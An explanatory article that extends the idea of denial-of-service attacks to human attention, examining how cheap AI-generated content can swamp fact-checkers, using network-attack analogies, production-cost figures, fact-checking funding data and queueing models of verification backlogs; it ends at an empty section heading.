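# Cognitive denial-of-service: floods of AI-generated content and the limits of verification

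## Denial-of-service attacks and their extension to human attention

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service unavailable by using up a limited resource, such as bandwidth, memory or processing time. Cognitive denial-of-service extends the idea to human attention. A person or institution loses the ability to act on good information because more claims arrive than they can check, whether or not anyone intended it. This can affect intelligence analysts, company executives, election officials or ordinary voters. They may miss a true and urgent report, see it too late, or disbelieve it because so many of the reports around it were false.

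Interest in the idea has grown with generative AI. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a theoretical paper on drawing conclusions under limited attention, treats plausible content as taking no effort to generate but still a lot of effort to verify. Verification means establishing whether a claim is true and whether an item is what someone says it is, for instance whether a photograph shows last night's air strike. Synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered, takes time to check even when it is true.

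### How a denial-of-service attack works

A public server accepts requests from anyone and must use some of its resources to determine which ones deserve an answer. An attacker exploits this by sending requests that take far less work to make than to handle, until the server has no resources left for honest users.

*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI, distinguishes between attacks from one or a few computers and distributed attacks (DDoS), in which many machines send traffic at once. Often the attacker has compromised these machines and joined them into a "botnet". Distributing an attack increases its volume and prevents the defender from stopping it by blocking a single address.

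The crudest method is a volume flood, in which the attacker sends enough traffic to fill the target's network link. The content of the traffic hardly matters. This method gives attackers little leverage because they need at least as much bandwidth as the victim, which is one reason botnets are useful.

Computers open a connection over TCP, the protocol beneath much web and mail traffic, with a three-step handshake. The client sends a packet called a SYN, the server acknowledges it, and the client acknowledges the server's reply. Until that last packet arrives, the server has to keep a record of the half-open connection. *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (Eddy, 2007) explains how a SYN flood exploits this. An attacker sends SYN packets without ever completing the handshake, until half-open connections fill the server's table (the "backlog") and the server turns other clients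 away.

An attacker can keep a server's backlog full with very few packets. Default backlogs held from half a dozen to several dozen entries, and a server might keep an unanswered entry for 75 seconds before discarding it. To keep a backlog of B entries full when each lasts T seconds, an attacker needs to send B/T packets a second. For 48 entries and 75 seconds, that is 0.64 packets a second, or fewer than forty a minute. The server is nowhere near running out of memory. An entry took a little over 1,300 bytes in one version of Linux, so a full backlog of 48 occupies some 62 kilobytes. The attack succeeds because it reaches the limit that engineers had placed on the backlog to protect memory.

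The attack depends on requests that nobody will complete or withdraw, so the attacker has to forge return addresses that won't respond. A live machine that received an unrequested acknowledgement would send back a reset, which would immediately free the entry. The attack blocks only new connections and doesn't affect established ones.

One obvious defence is a shorter timer, which clears bogus entries sooner. But as Eddy points out, it also cuts off some legitimate callers on slow connections, and the attacker can compensate by sending proportionally faster. SYN cookies work better because the server stores nothing at first. It encodes the details of the connection in its own acknowledgement and reconstructs them if the caller answers, so a caller who never answers takes up no space.

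Application-layer attacks use requests that look like ordinary ones. A sender can request a search of a whole catalogue with one line of text, but the server may take a long time to search its database. A modest number of such searches can fully occupy the processor while using almost none of the network link's capacity.

In an amplification attack, the attacker uses other people's machines to send traffic to the victim. Some internet services run over UDP, a protocol that does not check whether a packet's return address is genuine. The attacker sends such a service a request with the victim's address as the return address, and the service sends the victim a much longer reply. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* measures amplification as the number of bytes in the reply divided by the number in the request. The ratio is 28 to 54 for the domain name system, which turns website names into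 numerical addresses, about 557 for the protocol that synchronises computers' clocks, and 10,000 to 51,000 for Memcached, a program that stores data for quick retrieval. At the top of that range, one kilobyte of requests produces 51 megabytes of replies. Such attacks are hard to detect because the traffic comes from large servers that the victim has good reason to trust.

Attackers combine these methods, and the categories overlap. Amplification, for instance, is usually a way of producing a volume flood.

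### From servers to people

The economist Herbert Simon supplied the premise for extending denial-of-service attacks to human attention in a 1971 essay, before the public internet existed. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from the essay, in which Simon argues that information consumes its recipients' attention much as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon also argues that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and that the full cost of a newspaper includes the time a subscriber spends reading it. *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), a commentary on the essay, identifies the shift in focus from the supply of information to the scarcity of attention as its main contribution. Simon concludes that a computer or department meant to relieve overload helps only if it absorbs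 more information than it puts out.

Simon saw overload as a condition of modern life, but in the early 2000s computer security researchers began to treat it as something an enemy could inflict. Some of them still distinguished attacks on machines from attacks on minds. In *Cognitive Hacking*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003) defined cognitive hacking as attacks that succeed only by changing what users perceive and do. They contrasted it with denial of service, which they saw as operating entirely inside computers and networks.

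A group at Georgia Tech had already begun to connect the two. In *Guarding the next Internet frontier*, Ahamad, Mark and colleagues (2002) wrote of "denial of information attacks", a phrase that became the name of a research project. The summary of Georgia Tech's *DoI* project describes attempts to confuse an information system by deliberately adding noise that looks like useful information, which makes it hard for users to find what they need. The researchers proposed distinguishing useful information from noise by the regularity of the patterns in which people create and consult it, and by the source's known ability to meet its users' needs. Much of the group's published work dealt with spam, first in e-mail and on web pages and later on social networks.

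*A framework for countering denial-of-information attacks* (Conti and Ahamad, 2005) defines these attacks as ones that degrade a user's ability to "seek, assimilate, and process information". An attack can meet this definition even if no computer fails and every message arrives as its sender intended.

In 2018, researchers surveying malicious uses of AI included "denial-of-information attacks" among their scenarios for political security. They imagined bots generating so much "false or merely distracting" information that it swamps the channels people rely on. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) developed the analogy into a formal model of people who monitor streams of alerts. By 2026, usage had become loose. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), a blog post, applies "DDoS" to the effects of AI on scholarly publishing, software security and political discourse.

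The phrase "cognitive denial-of-service" has no single author and no agreed definition. The definition at the head of this section leaves out intent, whereas Georgia Tech's involves an adversary who plants the noise. This section's definition also requires that claims appear faster than they can be checked and that good information goes unused as a result. Each condition needs separate evidence. A count of fake articles or videos measures only supply, which can grow enormously without making anyone's decisions worse if people never look at most of it.

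### Human counterparts of the network attacks

Each network attack exhausts a particular resource, and for each of those resources a newsroom, an agency or a review board has something comparable.

| Network attack | What runs out in the machine | Human counterpart | What runs out in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume flood | Bandwidth of the network link | Thousands of posts, messages or submissions on one subject | Time to give each item even a glance |
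| SYN flood | Places in the table of half-open connections | Leads and allegations that nobody can quickly confirm or rule out | The number of inquiries a desk can keep open |
| Application-layer attack | Processing time | A few detailed, plausible dossiers | Hours of specialist work |
| Amplification | Bandwidth, by way of other people's servers | A planted story that journalists, platforms and officials repeat, query or rebut | The attention of everyone who has to deal with the echoes |

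*Epistemic Throughput* distinguishes between screening and verification, which helps in reading the table. Screening is a quick look at many items, such as scanning the abstracts of scientific papers. Verification is the slow, accurate examination of the few that survive, such as repeating an experiment. A volume flood overloads screening, and a good spam filter is a sensible response, but the filter won't stop a forged dossier that seems to deserve an expert's afternoon. Generative AI probably changes the application-layer row most, because spammers had volume long before language models, whereas a forgery good enough to occupy a specialist used to require a skilled forger.

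The human version of the SYN flood, like the original, depends on replies that never come. An editor can quickly clear a rumour that one telephone call refutes, just as a server clears a half-open connection when a reset arrives. The harder claims are those that no one can be reached to settle, such as a photograph of untraceable origin or the account of an anonymous witness who never answers a follow-up question. An editor who drops such leads after a day is doing the equivalent of shortening the server's timeout, and will lose some true stories that were slow to develop. Any form of triage, which means choosing which claims to check first, later or never, involves this kind of loss.

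Amplification is the loosest of the four parallels between network attacks and attacks on attention. Network amplification can be measured exactly as bytes out divided by bytes in, but human effort has no comparable unit. The mechanism is still similar enough, because a small input makes other people spread or process far more. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, did this by asking fact-checkers to examine fabricated items.

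### Where the analogy fails

People can decline to listen. Simon recalled a rule he learned from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gives a slow thinker time to find the hole in a fast talker's argument. *Economics of Information Overload* also records Simon's confidence that common sense protects people from the worst of their information environment. But the same essay notes that most people grew up with habits suited to scarce information and find it hard even to throw a book away. Someone who stops reading a flooded channel also misses the true reports along with the false, so ignoring a flood may complete the denial of service. Voters can often accept that loss, but an official with a legal duty to answer every submission does not have that option.

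Human overload also comes on gradually and is hard to see from outside. In a network attack, according to CISA, the most common symptom is that the website or service becomes unavailable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that overloaded reviewers instead keep approving and reporting at the usual rate, while whole batches pass with little or no examination. If that is right, an investigator would have to measure errors in the cleared cases, because the number of cases cleared would not reveal the problem.

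An individual's attention also declines gradually. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, list multitasking, long duration, stress, fatigue and heavy cognitive load among the conditions that weaken it. They add that people, unlike digital storage, cannot forget on demand. An analyst who has rejected a false story still remembers it, whereas a server that discards a bogus entry frees the whole slot.

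A larger difference is that a server treats honest users the same after a SYN flood as before it, whereas people who have met many fakes become warier of everything. Small Wars Journal (2025), writing about open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly available material), warns that detection software can mark real photographs as fake and so deepen the general scepticism. That scepticism produces the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that if reviewers cannot verify whether AI was used in a submission, they have to suspect all submissions, so each one takes longer to review, even if it is entirely human work.

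The paper argues that some of those reviewers will fall back on an applicant's affiliation or reputation. This partly parallels the network case, where a SYN flood spares connections that already exist. Overload similarly spares sources a checker already knows, while shutting out honest strangers.

Congestion can also arise without an attacker. This happens to networks when tickets for a popular concert go on sale, but an overloaded institution may face it permanently. *Flooded Zones Part 2* describes how AI has made papers and reviews easier to produce and submit, so that a scholarly publishing system that was already badly overloaded now receives many more submissions of lower average quality. Calling this a DDoS attack by AI is misleading, because the senders are mostly authors who want to publish, and many of them are the people the journals exist to serve. A journal therefore has no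 botnet to dismantle or hostile address to block. It can make submission harder or more expensive, or find ways to check more, and either course affects its honest authors.

### Persuasion, deepfakes and propaganda by volume

Unlike persuasion, cognitive denial-of-service can succeed even if nobody believes a single item, as long as rejecting the items takes up the time people needed to assess a true report. The two often occur together, because a flood that persuades some readers also occupies those who try to correct it.

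A single convincing deepfake (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person) deceives people without a flood of content. As a pre-AI example, Cybenko and colleagues cite one forged press release about the company Emulex, which several news services passed on without independent verification. Emulex's shares fell from $113 to $43 before trading halted, then recovered most of the loss by the end of the day.

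Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, coined the term "firehose of falsehood" in 2016 for a style of Russian propaganda. It sends large numbers of messages rapidly and repetitively through many channels, with no commitment to truth or even consistency. Like cognitive denial-of-service, it involves a high volume of messages, but it also works partly by persuasion, since people more readily believe a story that seems to come from several sources.

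"Flood the zone" is a political strategy associated with Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, who in 2018 called the media "the real opposition" and proposed dealing with them this way. A politician using the strategy announces and does newsworthy things so quickly that none holds attention for long. The material may be entirely genuine, as executive orders are, so the strategy strains the capacity of reporters and opponents to respond more than their capacity to verify.

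## How fast claims are produced and how fast they are checked

### The cost of producing a claim

A language model can write a plausible news article in under a minute for a cent or two. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article takes roughly 1,000 tokens. At the early 2026 output prices given by the technology blog Live in the Future, a thousand such articles, or about a million tokens, cost $0.40 with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and $14 with GPT-5.2, a much stronger one. A model that reasons at length before it writes uses more tokens, which can multiply the cost several times, but an article still costs only a few cents.

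Images and video cost more. In late 2025, Google charged about four cents for an image from its Gemini 2.5 Flash Image model, which took seconds to generate. OpenAI charged ten cents per second of video from Sora 2, so an eight-second clip cost 80 cents, and it took a few minutes to generate. These prices would deter hardly anyone. Even in 2024, Fenimore Harper's *£100 for 10 Hours of Misinformation* described a "red team" exercise in which researchers played an adversary and tried to make compelling misinformation, at a cost of £10 an hour.

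AI prices are also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. This 750-fold drop is unusually steep, since the average rate would give a drop of about 50-fold. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the longer report behind these figures, puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023.

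Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a second set.

None of these tests involves writing fake news, and further price cuts may hardly matter for routine articles. Someone who can already afford more articles than anyone will read gains little when the price of each drops from one cent to a tenth of a cent. Cheaper AI probably matters more for video and for the detailed forgeries that specialists spend time checking.

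Money helps explain why people produce so much AI-written news that few will read. PoliticsHome once listed "superficially plausible, but entirely fictional, local news websites" among the things that AI could make quickly and cheaply before an election. Many such sites now exist, often with a commercial motive. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the false stories that spread after a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that AI helped drive some of those stories, mainly for financial gain. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, which covers the same research, reports that 2,089 artificially generated sites worldwide look like news pages and have "little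 to no human oversight". Some of them earn money from advertising.

A site of this kind needs very few readers per article to recover the cost of writing it. If advertisers pay a dollar per thousand page views, an article that cost one cent to write breaks even after ten views. The operator therefore has a reason to publish on every subject that might attract a few views.

### Checking one video

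In October 2026, people shared a video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced the clip to 2025 and identified it as AI-made (*AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine*, 2026). Such clips are now routine work for fact-checking organisations.

Someone on the staff first has to notice the clip, through a reader's tip, a monitoring tool or regular checks of certain accounts. This can take a while if the clip is spreading through private messaging groups, where a checker sees it only after a member passes it on.

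The checker next looks for the earliest copy of the video by running still frames through image search engines and working backwards through the results. This may take only minutes, and it can settle the matter, because a video uploaded in 2025 cannot show an event from autumn 2026, whether it was filmed or generated. Before generative AI, a large share of false war footage was old video from earlier wars, military exercises or video games with new captions, so finding the original was most of the work.

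A newly generated clip has no original for a reverse image search to find. The search would also find nothing for genuine footage that a witness uploaded ten minutes earlier, so an empty result doesn't show whether a clip is real. AI has therefore made one of the quickest steps in a check less useful, and more items need the slower ones. The mushroom cloud video was easier to check than it might have been because someone had reused an old fake. When someone generates a fresh clip for each false claim, at a cost of perhaps a dollar, checkers can't use that shortcut.

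If the search finds nothing, the checker tries to work out the video's location and date by comparing buildings, road junctions and hills with satellite and street-level images, then checking shadows and weather against the claimed date. For a real video, the work ends when the features match. An invented scene may not match any real place, and a checker who finds no match cannot easily tell whether the place doesn't exist or they haven't looked widely enough.

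The checker may then need to contact a resident who would have heard the explosion, a local official, a weapons specialist who can judge whether the blast looks right, or the person who posted the clip. Kate Wilkinson, a senior product manager at Full Fact, described this part of the work to PoliticsHome as understanding context, finding experts, analysing data and communicating the findings to communities affected by the misinformation.

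Finally, an editor reviews the draft and the organisation publishes it. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the field's main professional body, commit to documenting each check and its sources in enough detail for others to replicate it, an obligation the person who made the clip does not have.

Fact-checkers rarely publish how long each of these steps takes. *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Adair and colleagues, 2015) estimates that researching and writing a typical article about a factual claim takes about one day. The estimate comes from people who knew the trade, but it is rough and now old. Simple checks take much less time, and difficult ones take several days. If a checker's day costs an employer $200, a one-day check costs 20,000 times as much as an article produced for one cent.

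More staff or better software can shorten the parts of that day spent searching, transcribing and drafting, and AI tools already help with all three. The waiting is harder to shorten, because extra checkers do not make a reply arrive sooner. A witness answers when it suits them, a ministry replies after its officials have conferred, and a satellite company may have no clear picture of the site until the clouds move.

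A checker can, however, work on something else while waiting. Waiting delays each answer, but it reduces the number of checks a desk completes in a week far less than the same amount of time spent searching or writing. Waiting becomes a problem when unresolved inquiries fill all the places a desk has for them, as in a SYN flood. For an election rumour on polling day, the delay alone may make the check useless.

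### Claims that reach a checker

The count of 2,089 fake news sites measures how much AI content people produce, which can far exceed how much anyone sees. Even fewer claims need checking. A claim needs checking if somebody might act on it in a way that matters and no earlier check has settled it. A checker only has to sort these claims from the rest and check them.

The three quantities can change independently. A video with ten million views is still one video to check, although the views are a good reason to check it first. Ten thousand articles repeating one rumour also contain only one claim to check, as long as the checker recognises the repetition. AI makes the repetition harder to recognise, because a model can reword the rumour each time and give every version a different headline, location and supposed witness. A checker may then mistake copies for independent reports, and either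 investigate them separately or give the rumour too much credence.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up "nearly a quarter" of everything the charity checks. Because staff choose which claims to check, this figure doesn't measure how much of what people in Britain see online is fake, or how many of the falsehoods they see come from AI. Checkers look for claims that are doubtful, consequential and possible to settle, so they pass over the holiday photographs and football results that fill most people's feeds. The share could rise because AI fakes are spreading, because staff have started looking for them, or because staff have cut back on other subjects. The figure is better evidence about workload, though a quarter of the checks need not take a quarter of the hours.

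Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items, including videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, that people across the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact also worked with the University of Westminster to examine what effects such items might have. It calls the collection a snapshot of examples that show some of the potential effects, so the report's percentages apply only to these items and not to AI misinformation in general.

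The researchers classified the items with a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, had developed at Westminster. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, an account by the university's media research institute, sets out its three questions:

1. Would a person who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts, or is the claim only narrowly inaccurate?
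2. Do enough people believe it to bring about the harm in question?
3. Do those people have the capacity and motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeatedly?

How many people must believe a false claim before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. One believer is enough if the danger is that somebody takes a bogus medicine or attacks a stranger. A false claim may need thousands of believers to change the result of an election.

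The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items substantively false or misleading and 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They judged that 46 items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm and that the other 66 had little or none. If those 66 include all 18 narrowly inaccurate items, as the model implies, then 48 items were substantively false or misleading but had little or no potential for harm. The possible harms included riots, vigilante violence, financial scams, damage to health and reluctance to deal with the police. Most of the outcomes the researchers identified (39) could affect all or a large part of society, while ten could affect a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or police officers.

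These are forecasts of harm based on the content and its likely audience, and the researchers did not have to show that any harm occurred. Different people may also apply the model differently. According to a University of Wisconsin-Madison study of an earlier trial, quoted by CAMRI, using it consistently across individuals or organisations "poses a challenge". An analysis of 112 chosen examples also cannot establish Full Fact's much broader opening statement that more people in the UK now encounter more AI-generated misinformation than ever before, though that may well be true.

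The 66 low-risk items suggest that a desk could safely ignore a lot of AI fakery if it could identify the harmless items in advance. To help with this, the Westminster model includes seven questions that a checker answers when deciding whether to take up a claim. Africa Check, Full Fact and the French news agency AFP tested the questions in a six-month trial in 2024, covering 100 false claims. The Wisconsin researchers found that the questions helped checkers quickly filter out claims with little potential for harm. The answers are provisional, because the checker doesn't yet know whether the claim is false. A second list of 14 questions gives a firmer classification, but only after somebody has checked the claim.

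Research on social media also suggests that much synthetic content creates little work for checkers. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-made posts with others in a set of 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. The AI-made posts were more often about entertaining subjects. A fake video of a celebrity or an animal can reach a huge audience without giving anyone a reason to interview witnesses. The comparison has the same limitation as Full Fact's figures, though, because it covers only posts that volunteers thought worth correcting.

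### The number of checkers and their funding

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the annual count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, reports 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, including the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which the newspaper dropped after its longtime author took a buyout. The overall loss is modest, and there are still more than twice as many projects as at the end of 2016.

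Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, about three-quarters of the network's members. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and nearly three-quarters had budgets under $500,000. If five people each finish one check a day, they complete 25 in a working week, whereas a language model can write 25 articles in less than half an hour.

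In the same survey, 38% of the organisations reported cutting full-time staff in 2025 and 23% reported adding some, whereas the year before 15% had made cuts and 43% had grown. About 45% lost revenue. Some 67% called their finances vulnerable, and another 9% said they were in crisis, which meant they had trouble meeting payroll or might close within six months. The share of organisations checking claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%, and the share covering every other topic in the survey fell too. The International Fact-Checking Network is unsure whether a shortage of money or deliberate choice explains the decline in coverage.

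The proportion of survey respondents with more than 30 full-time staff doubled to almost 16%, and the proportion with budgets of at least $1 million rose from 11% to 17%. Some of that growth may reflect a change in who answered the survey. Broadcasters have moved resources from checking statements to authenticating pictures. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) describes how the BBC and Australia's ABC replaced their fact-checking units with BBC Verify and ABC Verify, partly in response to suspected AI-generated content.

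Much of the financial trouble comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it announced the end of the programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) lists nearly 160 projects in the programme early that year, about a third of all active fact-checking projects worldwide.

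Meta's programme supplied an average of 34% of survey respondents' revenue in 2025, down from 46% in 2024, while the share from a similar TikTok programme fell from 12% to 5%. This is a smaller retreat than Watt and Riedlinger describe when they write that other platforms followed Meta and that their voluntary funding "vanished". Of the organisations that reported their income from Meta, more than a third still got over half their revenue from it, and Meta could extend its American decision to other countries. Logically Facts, a sizeable operation based in Ireland, has already closed because it lost revenue from Meta and TikTok.

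In its annual report on the UK's information environment, Full Fact (2026) says major platforms have also cut moderation capacity and weakened their verification systems, just as synthetic media became cheaper and more convincing. With fewer moderators, more false posts stay up long enough that someone else has to deal with them.

The US government has dismantled most of the units that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew its authority. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the small office that had taken over the center's work, accusing it of helping to censor Americans. In August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence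 Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

Newsrooms can't easily replace these units. Their analysts spent more time on who was behind a story than on whether it was true, and they could draw on intercepted communications, financial records and other evidence that journalists can't demand. Knowing who is behind a story can save checkers a lot of work. If they learn that one operator runs 200 news sites, they can treat the sites as a single source when they might otherwise have had to consider each article separately.

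## How a backlog of unchecked claims forms

Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's models of calls coming into Copenhagen's telephone exchange. It can also show how a shortage of checkers leads to late or missing answers. The basic version needs only the arrival rate, λ, which is the number of claims needing a check that come in each day, and the service rate, μ, which is the number a desk can check each day.

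### A desk that checks 20 claims a day

The simplest queue has one server, here a single checker who takes claims in the order they arrive. Claims arrive at random, independently of each other. The length of a check also varies at random, with many short checks and a few long ones, and every claim stays in the queue until it is checked. If the average arrival rate λ is below the average rate μ at which the checker can check claims, the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(μ − λ).

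Suppose the checker can complete 20 claims a day, or one every 24 minutes of an eight-hour day.

| Claims arriving per day | Share of the day the checker is busy | Average time from arrival to answer | Average number of claims on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | a tenth of a day | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | a quarter of a day | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | one day | 19 |
| 25 | 100% | no stable average | grows by 5 a day |

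Going from 16 claims a day to 19 adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the average time to an answer. Each check still takes 24 minutes on average, so nearly all the extra time is waiting. A queue forms even when the checker has spare time, because claims sometimes arrive in bunches and the checker can't use a quiet morning to check claims that arrive in the afternoon. The less spare time there is, the longer each bunch takes to clear. An attacker can therefore delay the average answer by most of a day by adding just three claims a day, without exceeding the desk's capacity.

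Uneven checks make the delay worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people reviewing AI output as a queue, and they use a more general formula for the average wait before a check begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × 1/μ

Here ρ is λ/μ, the share of the day the checker is busy, and c² measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest queue c² is 1, so at 16 claims a day the wait is 0.2 of a day, and the check itself takes the rest of the quarter-day. If every check took exactly 24 minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. If most checks were very quick and a few were very long, c² might be 4, and the wait would rise to half a day with the same average checking time. A few elaborate forgeries can therefore delay every claim behind them, as in an application-layer attack.

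Mistakes also add to the queue. A claim the desk wrongly cleared may come back as a complaint or correction, which Bartolucci and Vivo treat as rework for the same people. At 19 new claims a day, the desk has no spare capacity if 5% of checks come back.

Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less carefully. A reviewer glances at an item to estimate its chance of containing an error, and examines it only if that chance exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the harm done by delaying the rest of the queue for a minute of checking, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk of error, and K is the loss if an error gets through. As the queue lengthens, θ rises and more items pass unexamined. In one worked example, risky items became more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passed items with almost a one-in-three chance of error,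 even though more of the items needed examining.

Those percentages depend on values that Bartolucci and Vivo chose, but research on patent examiners points the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that when a promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### When arrivals exceed capacity

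If 25 claims arrive each day and the desk checks 20, the backlog grows by five a day on average. After 100 days, 500 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait 25 days. If arrivals then fall back to 16 a day, the desk can clear only four old claims a day and needs another 125 days to catch up. Even a single burst of 200 claims, on top of the usual 16 a day, takes about 50 days to clear, so delays can continue long after the sender stops.

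The order in which the desk checks claims determines which ones are answered late or not at all. If it takes the oldest first, delays grow until every answer comes too late for anything urgent. If it takes the newest first, it checks about 80% of the claims fairly promptly and never reaches the rest. Taking the newest first is usually better for news, but a sender who knows the desk does this can bury a true report by sending more claims just after it.

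The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had to make this kind of choice. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software security flaws, and its analysts "enrich" entries with details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

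In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry and reduced the work it does on those it accepts. It now gives priority to flaws that could do the most widespread damage, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It no longer routinely produces its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and it re-analyses an altered entry only if it knows the change matters. NIST concedes that the new criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it invites users to email requests for any they think it has missed.

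If arrivals keep growing by a fixed percentage, hiring can only postpone an overload. *Flow-by-Flow* defines an institution's load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs, and calculates that if load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in load would delay it by 11.4 years. At the desk, claims growing 30% a year from 16 a day would pass the checker's limit of 20 in about ten months. A second checker would extend this to three and a half years, and also halving the growth rate to 15% would extend it to about six and a half. That extra time is the argument for fees and other measures that limit how much people submit. These calculations are theoretical, and 30% is an example rather than a measured rate.

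### Ten genuine claims among two hundred

A desk that can't check every claim has to choose which ones to check. Suppose 200 claims arrive in one day, ten of them genuine and important and the other 190 fabricated, and the desk has time to check 20. If it picks them at random, it will check one genuine claim on average, with about a one-in-three chance of checking none. A second checker would double the average to two.

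If the attacker then sends ten times as many fakes, there are 1,910 claims, and two checkers together reach about one genuine claim every five days. The extra 1,710 fakes cost $17 at a cent each. To get back to one genuine claim a day, the desk would need 191 checks a day instead of the original 20. If a checker costs $200 a day, each check costs $10, so the 171 additional checks cost $1,710, a hundred times what the attacker spent on the extra fakes.

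Good triage helps much more than a second checker. Suppose a quick look marks 80% of the genuine claims as promising but only 10% of the fakes. The promising pile then contains eight genuine claims and 19 fakes, and with 20 checks the desk reaches about six genuine claims instead of one. The table shows the average number of genuine claims the desk reaches in a day. The last column covers the case where the attacker has learned what the desk looks for, and 80% of the fakes pass the quick look too.

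| Claims and checks | Random choice | Good triage | Triage that the attacker imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, 20 checks | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 200 claims, 40 checks | 2.0 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,910 claims, 20 checks | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1,910 claims, 40 checks | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

If the number of fakes grows tenfold, even good triage leaves too many to check, because a tenth of them is now 190 items. Screening also takes time. At a minute each, sorting 1,910 claims would take nearly 32 hours, or a full working day for four people.

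When fakes imitate the features a desk looks for in triage, triage loses its whole benefit, even if the volume of claims stays the same. The desk can even do worse than if it chose claims at random. Fabricated reports may come with tidy documents, named sources and clear pictures, while a frightened witness sends two blurred photographs and no explanation. If 95% of the fakes look promising but only half the genuine claims do, 20 checks reach about 0.5 genuine claims on average. A language model can easily produce the tidy version, so a desk that favours polished reports is vulnerable.

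Five per cent is also a high share of genuine claims compared with computer security, where staff sort through automatic warnings of possible attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At such rates, even a screener that makes few mistakes, whether a person or an AI detector, passes far more false alarms than real attacks. The survey also defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. For the desk with 200 claims and 20 checks, this rate is 90%.

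Fact-checkers already have to prioritize. Those interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) overwhelmingly said they could not check and publish everything they thought important. If a claim takes too long or needs too many resources, they tend to do easier ones first and return to it later. This gets more claims checked, but under a sustained flood of simple fakes they may never run out of easier claims, and a true report that is hard to confirm could remain unchecked indefinitely.

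### Choosing what to check when the attacker knows the rules

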